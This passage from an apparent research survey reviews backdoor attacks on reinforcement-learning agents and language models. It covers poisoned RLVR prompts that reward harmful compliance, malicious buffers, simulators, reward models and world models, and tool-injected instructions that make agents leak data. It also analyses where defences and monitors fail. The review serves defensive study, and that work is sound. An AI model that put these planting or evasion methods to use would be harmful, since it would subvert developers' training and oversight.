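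No feature vector is longer than 1, so each flip contributes at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 12, that is 60 flips. Sixty may not be enough, and deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general. The attack changes stored preferences but no software, so it tests the preference store's contents rather than a malicious component.

### How an honest verifier can reward a backdoor

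Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO with a verifier as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. This is right, but the prompts may still come from outside. In April 2026, Guo, Shi and colleagues had already shown in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor.

Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. The trigger is a long set of instructions and examples surrounding both. It leads the model to stop if it refuses the request, and to continue to the problem if it complies. The verifier checks only the answer to the problem, so a refusal earns nothing, while a harmful response followed by the right answer earns the full reward.

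In the earlier example, suppose the model complied and solved the problem in the two rewarded responses, and refused in the other six. GRPO makes every token in the two responses more likely, including the harmful part. If the model had refused in all eight, the rewards would have been equal and it would have learned nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore depends on the model sometimes complying before training.

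In the attack by Guo and colleagues, the verifier correctly accepts the maths answer, and a perfect maths checker would give the same reward. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the verifier, because it checks only part of the response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* discusses a different problem, in which a verifier accepts a response that fails the task, such as code that passes the available tests but breaks on other inputs.

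Guo and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added the 200 prompts to about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 coding problems. Averaged over all models and tasks, the rates of harmful responses with the trigger present were:

- 13.9% for the original models
- 15.3% for models trained only on clean problems
- 69.0% for models trained on the mixture, with a range of 60.5% to 76.3%

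The second figure shows that the trigger alone had little effect on normally trained models. The average rise over the original models is about 55 percentage points, so it is unclear where the abstract's 73% comes from. The abstract also gives the share of poisoned data as less than 2%, but it was about 2.4% for maths.

This is a triggered backdoor in the full sense, because the models behaved almost normally without the trigger. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0 on maths after training on the mixture and 64.7 after clean training. Its safety scores without the trigger were 33.2 and 33.5. The attack's main weakness is its long trigger, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect.

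They also compared training methods. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to reach a similar success rate, and RLHF was the hardest to backdoor. But the verifier-trained backdoor carried over better to other kinds of harmful task. In one model it succeeded 81.9% of the time on such tasks, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

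Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited the same limit on what a verifier checks, but through a malicious participant in shared training. In decentralised GRPO, several participants generate responses, exchange them, and train on the whole collection. The malicious participant supplied a quarter of the responses, which earned full rewards because they contained correct answers alongside the unwanted text.

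Within 40 rounds, the honest participants' models were adding a meaningless phrase to almost all their answers. In a coding task, over half of their programs came to include a library that an attacker might control. The shared responses serve as a rollout buffer, so the attack somewhat resembles TrojanentRL. But the attacker changes neither the rewards nor the honest participants' software, and most of the planted behaviours do not depend on a secret trigger.

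### Compromised environments, reward models and verifiers

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, came closest to compromising a task environment. They considered a developer who records a strong "teacher" agent at work and trains a smaller "student" on the recordings. The attacker controls a tool or web page that the teacher uses and places instructions there that make the teacher leak private data.

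In a test with customer-service tools, 200 of the 4,000 recordings were poisoned this way. The trained student leaked data every time it encountered the same instructions, compared with 17% of the time before training. In a web-browsing test, the rate rose from 41% to 91.7%. The rates before training are needed for comparison because the instructions could fool some agents without any backdoor. Unlike the malicious simulator in Daze, the environment did not have to make the attacker's action more rewarding, because the student learned by imitation.

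Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on an agent that already had a backdoor. Three passes of GRPO on clean tasks raised its task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, however, clean PPO suppressed the backdoor, probably because their reward model penalised harmful responses, whereas a reward for finishing the task does not penalise leaking data.

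Researchers have also put backdoors into models that score text. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes a reward model backdoored through poisoned training data and tests how it scores triggered responses. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that grade other models' answers. Poisoning 1% of a grader's training data tripled the score it gave the attacker's model. *BadJudge* concerns evaluation, but a developer could also use such a grader to supply rewards.

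The nearest work on verifiers is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which degraded a verifier in seven ways and trained a language model against each version. Errors that made the verifier too generous did more damage to the model than errors that made it too strict. The study models accidental flaws and includes no attacker or trigger.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies malicious code in a supplied component. The user downloads a model with the code that defines it, and runs this code inside an otherwise honest training program. The attack steals private training data and does not involve reinforcement learning.

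No published study appears to have planted a triggered backdoor in a language model through a tampered verifier, a malicious reinforcement learning environment or a ready-made reward model. Such a study may well exist, though, because researchers are publishing quickly and often describe similar attacks under different names.

A model can learn to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears during training. This is an obstacle for an attacker who supplies a reward model or verifier, because they normally control the scores but not the prompts. Sanderson and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same poisoned preference data for the reward model and for PPO, so the trigger also appeared in the language model's training. A shared environment often supplies both the task and the reward, so it may be the most exposed of these components.

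## What defences can and cannot see

A defender who examines a finished agent may find a backdoor without knowing how it got there. But the defender needs clean observations, a simulator, or retraining code. If these come from the supplier who planted the backdoor, the defence may fail even though it worked in published tests.

### Filtering the observations

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed state sanitisation, which filters what the agent observes and leaves its weights alone. The defender:

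1. collects observations from a clean environment
2. calculates which combinations of pixels vary in them, and by how much
3. keeps the combinations that vary most, as the columns of a matrix U, and calls these the safe subspace
4. replaces each new observation s with its projection UUᵀs, which discards everything outside the safe subspace.

A white square in the corner of the Breakout screen is easy to remove this way. That corner never changes in ordinary play, so the safe subspace doesn't include it. The method worked in tests on two Atari games, but its guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace.

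*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) uses a trigger that breaks this assumption. The trigger is a single tile missing from Breakout's wall of bricks, in a pattern that looks ordinary but cannot occur under the game's rules. Bricks disappear all the time in normal play, so the safe subspace has to include those pixels. The filter removed the white-square trigger but not the missing-tile trigger, even with 32,768 clean samples. It also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

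*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar filter to programs that control mobile phone networks. It reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations, but it also assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

Results for simple triggers also conflict. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter cut the agent's normal score in Breakout by more than half. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the filter kept about 94% of the normal score in a shortened version of the game. *Plan2Cleanse* also reports identical scores and margins of error with and without the trigger for the filter, and likewise for BIRD. Either perfect removal or a copying mistake could explain this.

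A malicious buffer shouldn't affect the filter if the user collects the clean observations without it. A malicious simulator is a greater problem because it can add the trigger to these supposedly clean observations. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the simulator adds nine white pixels to 1% of the frames. Those pixels always change together, so their combined variance is 9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.09, instead of zero. Many other parts of the screen vary less than this, so the safe subspace would probably include the trigger.

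### Recovering the trigger and repairing the agent

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for a trigger, meaning a change to the observations that would activate a backdoor, using unusual rewards as evidence. It then fine-tunes the agent to remove the trigger's effect, limiting the influence of neurons that respond to it. The method needs a trained agent and a clean environment, but no knowledge of the attack or access to the original training.

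SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, reconstructs a backdoor's trigger from the agent's experience and retrains the agent to ignore it. This suits a user who has seen an agent fail and wants to know why, but it requires the trigger to appear while the defender is watching.

Yu and colleagues tested these defences and their own, BehaviorGuard, on agents backdoored with TrojDRL. The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes, and the time covers both preparation and running those episodes.

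| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445.3 | 33.1 | 722.2 | 114.1 | 14 minutes |
| Further PPO training | 435.1 | 309.0 | 762.1 | 752.0 | Not reported |
| State sanitisation | 212.2 | 220.7 | 281.8 | 428.9 | 2.2 hours |
| BIRD | 478.2 | 404.0 | 626.3 | 653.2 | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 505.5 | 570.9 | 880.1 | 951.5 | 6.8 hours |
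| BehaviorGuard | 465.2 | 517.8 | 775.1 | 783.2 | 35 minutes |

SHINE has the best scores here, but it is unclear how well it works. *Plan2Cleanse* could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after using the official code and exchanging emails with SHINE's first author.

BIRD and SHINE, the two repair methods, both did worse against an attack based on Q-Incept, which keeps its false rewards within the normal range. Yu and colleagues measure recovery as the share of the lost score that a defence restores. In Breakout, TrojDRL cut the score from 445.3 to 33.1 and BIRD raised it to 404.0, restoring 90% of the loss. Averaged over all environments, BIRD restored 88% of the loss from ordinary attacks but only 64% of the loss from the Q-Incept-based attack. For SHINE, the figures were 107% and 72%. Both methods also largely failed against InfrectroRL, which edits an agent after it has been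 trained.

A compromised component could do the most harm at the repair stage. Fine-tuning with a malicious buffer could plant the backdoor again, and a malicious simulator could also interfere with the search. In Daze's simulator, the agent loses almost no reward by obeying the trigger, so a defence that looks for a fall in rewards would find little, and fine-tuning in that simulator would teach the agent the backdoor again.

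### Watching the network's activations

The missing tile led Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis to look inside the network. Even if a trigger looks ordinary on screen, it has to change the agent's action, so it should leave some trace in the activations, the values that the neurons produce. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a clean environment and record the activations of 64 neurons. The experiment used 10,000 episodes.
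2. For each neuron, set a normal range, such as from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. When the agent is in use, count the activations that fall outside their ranges.
4. If the count passes a threshold, treat the episode as abnormal and hand control to a person or another backup.

They tested the method on a PPO agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. With the best settings, the detector flagged 92% of the episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

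If triggers are rare, a 3% false alarm rate might soon lead operators to ignore the detector. With the trigger in one episode in 1,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms for every true one. The researchers also tried nine sets of ranges, each with 80 thresholds, and highlighted the best result. A defender could use clean episodes to set the false alarm rate, but would need examples of the trigger to know which setting catches it.

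The test covered one type of agent in one small environment. The detector might miss InfrectroRL, which uses only one neuron in each layer. With ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, about 4% of 64 neurons, or two to three, normally fall outside their ranges at any moment. One more would barely change the count, however extreme its value, and the detector might not monitor that neuron.

The method needs no retraining, so a malicious buffer could not interfere with it through retraining. It does need an unmodified environment. If a malicious simulator showed the trigger on 1% of steps while the defender was setting the ranges, a limit at the 99.5th percentile might count the trigger's effects as normal, but a limit at the 98th percentile might still catch them.

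### Searching for triggers in a simulator

If an opponent's moves are the trigger, there may be no suspicious picture to find. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains a second agent to look for moves that make the suspect agent fail, and then retrains the suspect agent to resist them. *Plan2Cleanse* replaces the second agent with a tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. The defender doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data. The search works as follows:

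1. Choose moves for the opponent, simulate the game and record how much reward the suspect agent loses.
2. Explore more moves close to those that did the most damage, while still trying some at random.
3. Replay the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail.
4. When the agent is in use, watch for opponent moves close to the dangerous ones.
5. If one appears, simulate several alternatives to the agent's next action and take the one with the highest expected return.

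The researchers backdoored two kinds of simulated runner with the method from *BACKDOORL*. With up to 1,000 episodes per attempt, Plan2Cleanse found a valid trigger in 99.7% of attempts for the humanoid runner and 94.6% for the four-legged "ant". PolicyCleanse found one in about 60% of attempts for each. Random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant, at 58.6%, so this backdoor was not very hard to find. Tree search had the clearest advantage in a simulated phone network where the backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, with success rates of 73.5% for Plan2Cleanse and 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in agents without a backdoor.

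Protecting the agent during play was less successful. With the trigger present, the humanoid's win rate rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than the 47.0% of an agent with no backdoor. A planner simulated about 2,000 steps for each replacement action, which may explain why the defended agent did better than a normal one. For the ant, Plan2Cleanse reached a win rate of 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

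Atari triggers are usually patches, so for Atari the method divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over one at a time. If exactly one cell changes the agent's action when covered, that cell gets a vote. For a checkerboard trigger, 60 of 64 votes went to the trigger's location. But about a tenth of the test frames already contained the trigger. In a clean environment where the patch never appears, this version of the search would not find it.

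The method depends on the simulator. Suppose an agent trained in Daze's malicious simulator is about to take the target action in response to the trigger. A planner that used the same simulator could find that the target action was harmless and that every alternative led to several random moves. It would then recommend the target action, as the attacker intended. A defender would need a simulator from another source, although the researchers say this simulator can be moderately inaccurate because the planner looks only a few steps ahead.

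Testing SCAB would be useful, but the researchers did not do it. Its trigger is four idle steps, and in a game with six possible actions there are only 6⁴, or 1,296, sequences of that length to check. However, the victim responds by standing still for four steps, which often does it no harm, so the search would have to try the trigger at a moment when standing still mattered.

### Watching the agent's choices

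Yu and colleagues ignore the trigger and look at the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions. BehaviorGuard compares them with the averages from clean runs:

BDS = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

BDS stands for behavioural drift score. pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose there are four actions, each with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If a trigger makes the agent choose "right" with a probability of 0.97 and each other action with 0.01, the score is ½ × (7.2² + 3 × 2.4²), or about 35. The score averages about 2 on an ordinary step.

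To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so it would also flag about one clean run in 20. To protect an agent in use, it intervenes after five steps in a row with unusually high scores. It then replaces the agent's action half the time with the action that was most common at that point in clean runs.

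Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard against TrojDRL, MARNet (an attack on cooperating agents), triggers spread over several steps, and opponent triggers like those in *BACKDOORL*. In three competitive games, it detected 88% to 92% of triggered runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the attack with limited rewards, it restored 109% of the lost score, performing much better than BIRD or SHINE.

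Some of the scores are surprisingly good. In Breakout, for example, the agent scored 517.8 with the trigger and BehaviorGuard, and 445.3 without either. Over 1,000 episodes, a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. The replacement actions depend only on how many steps have passed, not on where the ball is, so it is unclear why they would help. The games may all have begun in much the same way, so that a memorised series of moves worked well. If so, the result might not carry over to tasks that vary more.

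It is also unclear where an ordinary user would get the clean averages. Yu and colleagues assume the user has only the suspect agent, but they compare backdoored agents with clean ones to show that a backdoor shifts an agent's choices even without the trigger. A user who calculated the averages from the suspect agent would treat any such shift as normal. The method could still detect a sudden change when the trigger appeared.

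The five-step rule could also make BehaviorGuard intervene too late against SCAB, whose victim stands still for only four steps. Yu and colleagues cite SCAB but do not test BehaviorGuard against it, and they leave attackers who deliberately keep the drift small to future work.

### Which entry points the tests cover

The table below compares defences by entry point. "Argued" means a paper makes a claim covering the attack but reports no experiment, and "untested" means there appears to be no published test. "Altered training data" covers attacks such as TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, in which the experimenter changes the data directly.

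| Defence | Altered training data | Malicious buffer | Malicious simulator | Malicious practice opponent | Agent from a malicious developer | Edited checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sanitisation | Tested, mixed results | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| BIRD | Tested, mostly worked | Argued to fail if the buffer is reused | Untested | Untested | Tested, worked | Tested, mostly failed |
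| SHINE | Tested, results disputed | Argued to fail if the buffer is reused | Untested | Untested | Tested, worked | Tested, mostly failed |
| Activation monitoring | Tested in one small environment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Plan2Cleanse | Tested, worked | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested, found triggers but protected unevenly | Untested |
| BehaviorGuard | Tested, worked | Argued to work | Argued to work | Argued to work | Tested, worked | Argued to work |
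| Further training | Tested, mixed results | Argued to fail if the buffer is reused | Untested | Tested, removed little | Tested, partly worked | Untested |

The results for a malicious developer come from agents backdoored with *BACKDOORL*-style attacks. Yu and colleagues say that further training failed in all three of their competitive games, although it restored 31% to 70% of the lost win rate. BehaviorGuard's "argued" entries rest on their general claim that backdoors shift an agent's choices "regardless of attacks". That claim is weakest for InfrectroRL because its added pathway should stay inactive until the trigger appears.

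The three columns for supplied training components contain only one experiment, the fine-tuning of SCAB's victim. This lack of experiments probably matters least for the buffer, because TrojanentRL's agents behave much like TrojDRL's. It matters more for the simulator, because several defences also use it as their baseline for what is normal.

### What software controls would catch

Software controls act earlier, when a component arrives or runs. Pinning a dependency means requesting one exact version instead of the latest, preferably with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A hash check would have blocked the malicious torchtriton for anyone who had recorded the genuine package's hash, and a pinned version would have protected LiteLLM users from the new releases. Pinning does nothing if the chosen version is already malicious, and would even keep a malicious buffer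 in place for longer.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would expose a file that someone had altered on a download server. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, and the author of a malicious buffer could give it a valid signature. The person who put the backdoor in XZ Utils had permission to prepare releases, so a valid signature would have been no protection. When attackers take over an account, as happened with PyTorch Lightning, a signature helps only if they can't also use the signing key.

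Provenance records, which SLSA helps to standardise, list the source code and build process that produced a file. They could have revealed that the released packages of XZ Utils didn't match its public source. For an agent, the record would also list the simulator, the training libraries, any practice opponents and the original checkpoint. It couldn't show that any of these was safe, but if someone later found a malicious buffer in one version of a library, it would show which agents to retrain.

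Code review could catch a malicious buffer because a normal buffer doesn't need code that checks for a white patch or rewrites a reward. Small studies of backdoored network definitions suggest that reviewers often miss malicious code, especially if nobody has warned them. A simulator supplied as a compiled program is also harder to review.

Isolation means running a component on a separate machine or with few permissions. It can stop a simulator from reading passwords or editing the agent's weights, but it would not stop Daze or SCAB, which work through the component's normal exchanges with the agent.

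A buffer is easier to test than most components because it should return exactly the observations, actions and rewards it received. A user could keep a separate copy of the data and compare it with what the buffer returns. If a malicious buffer altered one step in 4,000 at random, the rate in most of the TrojanentRL experiments, the chance of finding no change in 20,000 steps would be (1 − 1/4,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Malicious code might behave normally in a short test, so it would be safer to compare the data throughout training. The copying code would also need to come from a different source than the buffer.

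An Atari emulator allows a similar test, because two untampered copies should show the same screens if they start from the same state and receive the same actions. Physics simulators are harder to compare, since two untampered programs may calculate a collision slightly differently and soon produce different positions for the same objects.

### Comparing agents trained with different components

A user could also train one agent with the suspect library and another with an independently written one, then compare their scores. But a successful backdoor barely changes the score when the trigger is absent, and scores can vary widely between training runs with the same settings, as they did for Daze in Hopper.

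Suppose that normal agents average 400 points in Breakout, with a standard deviation of 60 between training runs. TrojanentRL's agent kept 97.8% of the normal score there, which would be a loss of 8.8 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 60 × √2, or about 85 points, so one comparison would show almost nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs needed with each library is roughly

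n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60²/8.8² ≈ 729

That is 1,458 training runs. If each took ten hours, one machine would need about 20 months. Even then, the result would show only that the two libraries produced different scores, which could be due to an ordinary difference in the code.

Comparing agents takes many runs mainly because the user does not know the trigger. TrojanentRL's agent lost 40.8% of its score when the patch appeared, which would leave it about 168 points below a normal agent that ignored the patch. By the same formula, a user who knew the trigger would need only two runs with each library, though a few more would be safer because the formula is unreliable for so few runs.

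Comparing the agents' actions instead of their scores would partly avoid this problem. A user could run both agents on the same observations and investigate when their actions differed. But two agents without backdoors often choose different actions in a game such as Breakout, where many actions are safe. The comparison would be more useful in a task where few actions are safe, such as driving through a crossing.

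The clearest comparison changes only one component. If the user replaces the buffer but keeps the same starting weights and random numbers, two buffers without backdoors should produce the same training data and, in principle, the same agent. But calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly, and these differences grow during training, so the stored data from the first few updates is easier to compare than the finished agents. Checking only this early data would miss a buffer that starts altering data later. Changing one component also cannot expose backdoors in the parts that both runs share, which often include PyTorch and Gymnasium.

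## Which components have been studied, and why so few

Researchers have published backdoors that enter an agent through its rollout buffer, simulator or practice opponent. For many other parts of the training pipeline, they have only altered the data the part handles or shown a similar attack outside reinforcement learning.

The table below is based on a search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026, which looked for most of the components by name. The newest relevant results are from September 2026. "Published" means a study planted a triggered backdoor through the component. "Same data only" means an attacker changed the data the component handles without supplying a malicious version of the component.

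| Component | Status | Nearest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout buffer | Published | TrojanentRL |
| Replay buffer | Same data only | SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which edit stored experience |
| Simulator | Published | Daze |
| Wrappers and observation normalisation | Same data only | TrojDRL and DGBA, which alter observations |
| Reward code | Same data only | TrojDRL and TooBadRL, which replace rewards |
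| Reward model | Published, with reservations | A reward model that passed its trigger to GPT-2 |
| Verifier | None found | Poisoned prompts that an honest verifier rewards |
| Opponent policy | Published | SCAB |
| Optimiser | Supervised precedent only | Reordered training examples |
| Random number generator | Precedents outside reinforcement learning only | Manipulated data order, image processing and image generation |
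| Distributed workers | Published for malicious participants, none found for the workers' software | Backdoors split between several agents |
| Checkpoint loader | Loader code not searched, altered checkpoints published | InfrectroRL |
| Evaluation code | Not searched | Backdoored models that grade other models |
| World model | Published | Two attacks from September 2026 |

The search did not cover the code that loads checkpoints or evaluates agents, so there may be published attacks on either. For the components it did cover, finding no attacks is only weak evidence that none have been published, because researchers use different names for similar attacks and a search of preprints misses work that appeared only in a journal or a security advisory.

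### Gaps of different sizes

The research gaps for wrappers and reward code are smaller than they look. *TooBadRL* replaces the environment's reward with a large positive one when the trigger is present and the agent takes the target action. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* alters only the camera image. A malicious reward function or wrapper could make the same changes, and the agent would learn from them in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested whether a user would unknowingly install and train with such a component. Daze comes close, because its code wraps a benign simulator, but its attacker is the simulator's developer.

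Much less is known about the optimiser. The closest work is *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, in which a single pass through maliciously ordered data could undo everything a classifier had learned. The attack exploits how an optimiser responds to the order of batches but leaves the optimiser's code unchanged. The search found no studies of a backdoor in the optimiser itself.

Random number generators have been studied slightly more. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) identified only two attacks that exploited randomness in machine learning. One changed the order of the training data, and the other controlled the random alterations that training code makes to images. Both planted backdoors. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) described a backdoor in the random number generator used by diffusion models. An agent uses random numbers for more purposes than a classifier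 does, including to choose exploratory actions and often to set its starting positions, so results from classifiers may not apply to agents.

Distributed training is hard to classify because the attacker may be a participant or may supply the software. Gao and colleagues, who split a backdoor between several participants, wrote in 2024 that researchers seldom considered backdoors in decentralised reinforcement learning. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes backdoors that enter through individual agents' local models before the system combines those models. It lists BadRL as one of these attacks and describes it as compromising a few gradients. The original BadRL poisons selected training steps, so the 2026 paper may be using the name for a different attack. The attacker takes part in the training in all of this work, and the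 search found no studies of backdoors in the software that runs the workers.

The closest attack to a verifier backdoor is by Guo and colleagues, who poisoned the prompts but did not tamper with the verifier. InfrectroRL and Hong and colleagues' earlier attack on classifiers both alter the weights in the checkpoint file, not the program that reads it.

### A reward model that passed on its trigger

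*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a two-page paper, suggests that a ready-made reward model can pass on a backdoor to a language model trained with it. The researchers trained a reward model on film reviews, with a poisoning rate of 10% and the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. They then used it to train GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, adding the trigger to prompts. The resulting model classified 92.6% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% for a model trained without the attack. With the trigger, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. In one example, adding "cf" to the question made the model call a plainly hostile review positive.

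A normal model misclassifies only about 6% of reviews, so ordinary mistakes can't explain this result. The trigger word might have confused a normal model too, but Shi and colleagues don't report testing this.

It is less clear that the reward model was the entry point. Shi and colleagues describe users who train with the attacker's reward model and learning algorithm, but also an attacker who controls the whole training process and releases the finished model. An attacker who supplied only the reward model normally couldn't put "cf" in the user's training prompts.

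Other evidence suggests that this route is difficult. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data reduced a reward model's accuracy at detecting harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the researchers found it "surprisingly hard" to transfer the backdoor to the language model. Shi and colleagues may have succeeded because they poisoned a much larger share of the data and their model only had to change a one-word answer.

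### World models

In September 2026, two papers described backdoors in world models, which most agents in earlier backdoor research did not use. A world model is a neural network that has learned to imitate an environment. It turns an image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. An agent can train on these predictions or use them to test plans before acting. Both papers predict that people will share and reuse world models because training one can be expensive.

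Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, consider a user who downloads a world model and trains a new policy inside it, with clean data and the user's own reward function. The attacker has prepared the world model so that:

1. any image containing the trigger produces one particular internal state, the anchor, which also occurs in normal play
2. the target action keeps the agent at the anchor
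3. any other action leads to a state with a low value
4. further actions are unlikely to get the agent out of that state.

During training, the policy reaches the anchor in normal play and learns that the target action is the only safe choice there. It is never exposed to the trigger. When the trigger appears later, the world model converts the image into the anchor, and the policy takes the target action.

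This resembles Daze, in which an agent that ignores the trigger must then make several random moves. But a Daze agent must see the trigger during training, whereas here the attacker uses the trigger only when preparing the world model. An attacker who supplies a world model can therefore avoid the problem that Shi and colleagues' attacker would face with a reward model.

Riaño and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated figure that learns to walk. The trigger lowered its return from 961 to 42, and its movements were close to the target action on every triggered step. They then used the same world model to train a policy to run. The trigger produced the intended movement in only four of the figure's six joints, but the return still fell from 445 to 40. The attacker could therefore make the policy fail at a task they had not planned for, but with less control over how it failed.

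Fine-tuning the world model on clean data at an ordinary learning rate did not remove the backdoor. The policy then scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. A clean world model fine-tuned the same way gave scores of 957 without the trigger and 955 with it, so the trigger alone was harmless. A learning rate 30 times higher removed the backdoor's effect, but the policy then scored only 670 without the trigger.

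The attack was not always well hidden, because one of four poisoned world models stood out clearly in ordinary checks of its predictions. Riaño and colleagues did not test triggers in the physical world.

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked three systems that learn or plan with world models, using a magenta sphere in the scene as the trigger. The backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their clean performance, and an agent could keep taking the target action after the sphere had gone. However, the attacker first trains a complete agent and then adjusts its world model to suit the part that chooses actions. Because the user receives both parts together, the attack is closer to supplying a finished agent than a separate component.

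The threat to world models is still partly a prediction. Riaño and colleagues say they tested only two systems because few public world models come with complete, reproducible software for control. Researchers have therefore studied world models before many people rely on them, whereas buffers were in common use for years before TrojanentRL.

### Whether component backdoors were unexplored

The claim by Vyas and colleagues was probably right in the narrow sense, which covers only code in the training stack. The search found no triggered backdoor of this kind in reinforcement learning before July 2025. The closest earlier work is Entezami and Naseh's malicious training platform from March 2025, which plants no trigger.

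The claim was wrong in the broad sense, which covers anything that someone else supplies. Shi and colleagues had used a backdoored reward model in 2023, Gao and colleagues had studied malicious participants in 2024, and Liu and colleagues had posted SCAB in May 2025. Researchers had also been putting backdoors in finished agents since 2021 and in shared datasets since 2022. Vyas and colleagues cite none of this work except *BACKDOORL*.

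The InfrectroRL paper's classification also makes the gap look wider. Its comparison of attacks puts all five earlier ones at the "build" stage, when training takes place. One of these is BACKDOORL, whose attacker hands over a finished agent. By the paper's own definition, the point of infection for that agent's user would be the choice of a model, which is the stage the paper assigns to InfrectroRL.

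As of late 2026, researchers have studied component-specific backdoors in both the narrow and the broad sense. The evidence in the narrow sense is still thin, consisting mainly of one attack on one kind of buffer, tested in six Atari games, and the wrapper code that Daze uses to imitate a malicious simulator. In the broad sense, researchers have tested backdoors in simulators, opponents, reward models, world models and shared policies, although not all of these tests show that compromising the component alone would be enough.

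Three papers published within nine months made overlapping claims to be first:

| Paper | Date | Claim | Earlier work that limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (SCAB) | May 2025 | "The first documentation of a realistic attack that exploits the RL supply-chain" | The 2023 reward model and the March 2025 training platform |
| Vyas and colleagues (TrojanentRL) | July 2025 | "DRL component-specific backdoors remain unexplored" | SCAB and the 2023 reward model, in the broad sense |
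| Rathbun and colleagues (Daze) | February 2026 | Malicious simulator developers are a "previously unexplored threat" | TrojDRL's weak attacker, who controls what the environment returns |

The wording for SCAB comes from the version published at ICML in 2026, and the 2025 version may be worded differently. The claim depends mostly on the word "realistic". Liu and colleagues could fairly argue that the attack on the reward model isn't realistic because the attacker controlled too much of the training. The attack on the training platform is harder to exclude on these grounds, since the attacker only has to get people to use the software, but that attack has no trigger.

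Rathbun and colleagues can reasonably claim the first backdoor planted by a simulator without access to rewards. They also say that "all prior backdoor attacks", unlike theirs, assume the attacker can observe or change the agent's rewards, but SCAB had already dropped most of this assumption. Its opponent has no access to the victim's rewards, although it tracks its own losses, from which it can usually infer the victim's gains in a two-player game.

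They also claim to be the first to show a backdoor in an agent transferring to real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, from January 2026, reports experiments on a real TurtleBot3. Papers can spend months in review, so a difference of a few weeks doesn't establish who was first.

Researchers in this field often describe their topic as unexplored. Shi and colleagues called the security of reinforcement learning for language models "largely unexplored" in 2023, and Huang and colleagues said the same of backdoors in world-model agents in 2026. Each statement may be accurate about its narrow topic, but neither describes the wider literature.

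### Why researchers have studied so few components

There seems to be no published survey of why researchers choose the attacks they study. Some explanations for why so few components have been studied rest on documented facts, but it is always an inference that those facts are the reason.

One explanation is that the usual description of a task, (S, A, P, R, γ), specifies the rewards and transitions but not the program that stores or delivers them. For example, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker who intercepts each batch of experience after the agent has collected it, changes the states, actions or rewards, and passes the batch on before the policy update. A malicious rollout buffer could do this, but the paper classifies attacks by which of the three quantities the attacker changes rather than by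 component. Its attack also has no trigger.

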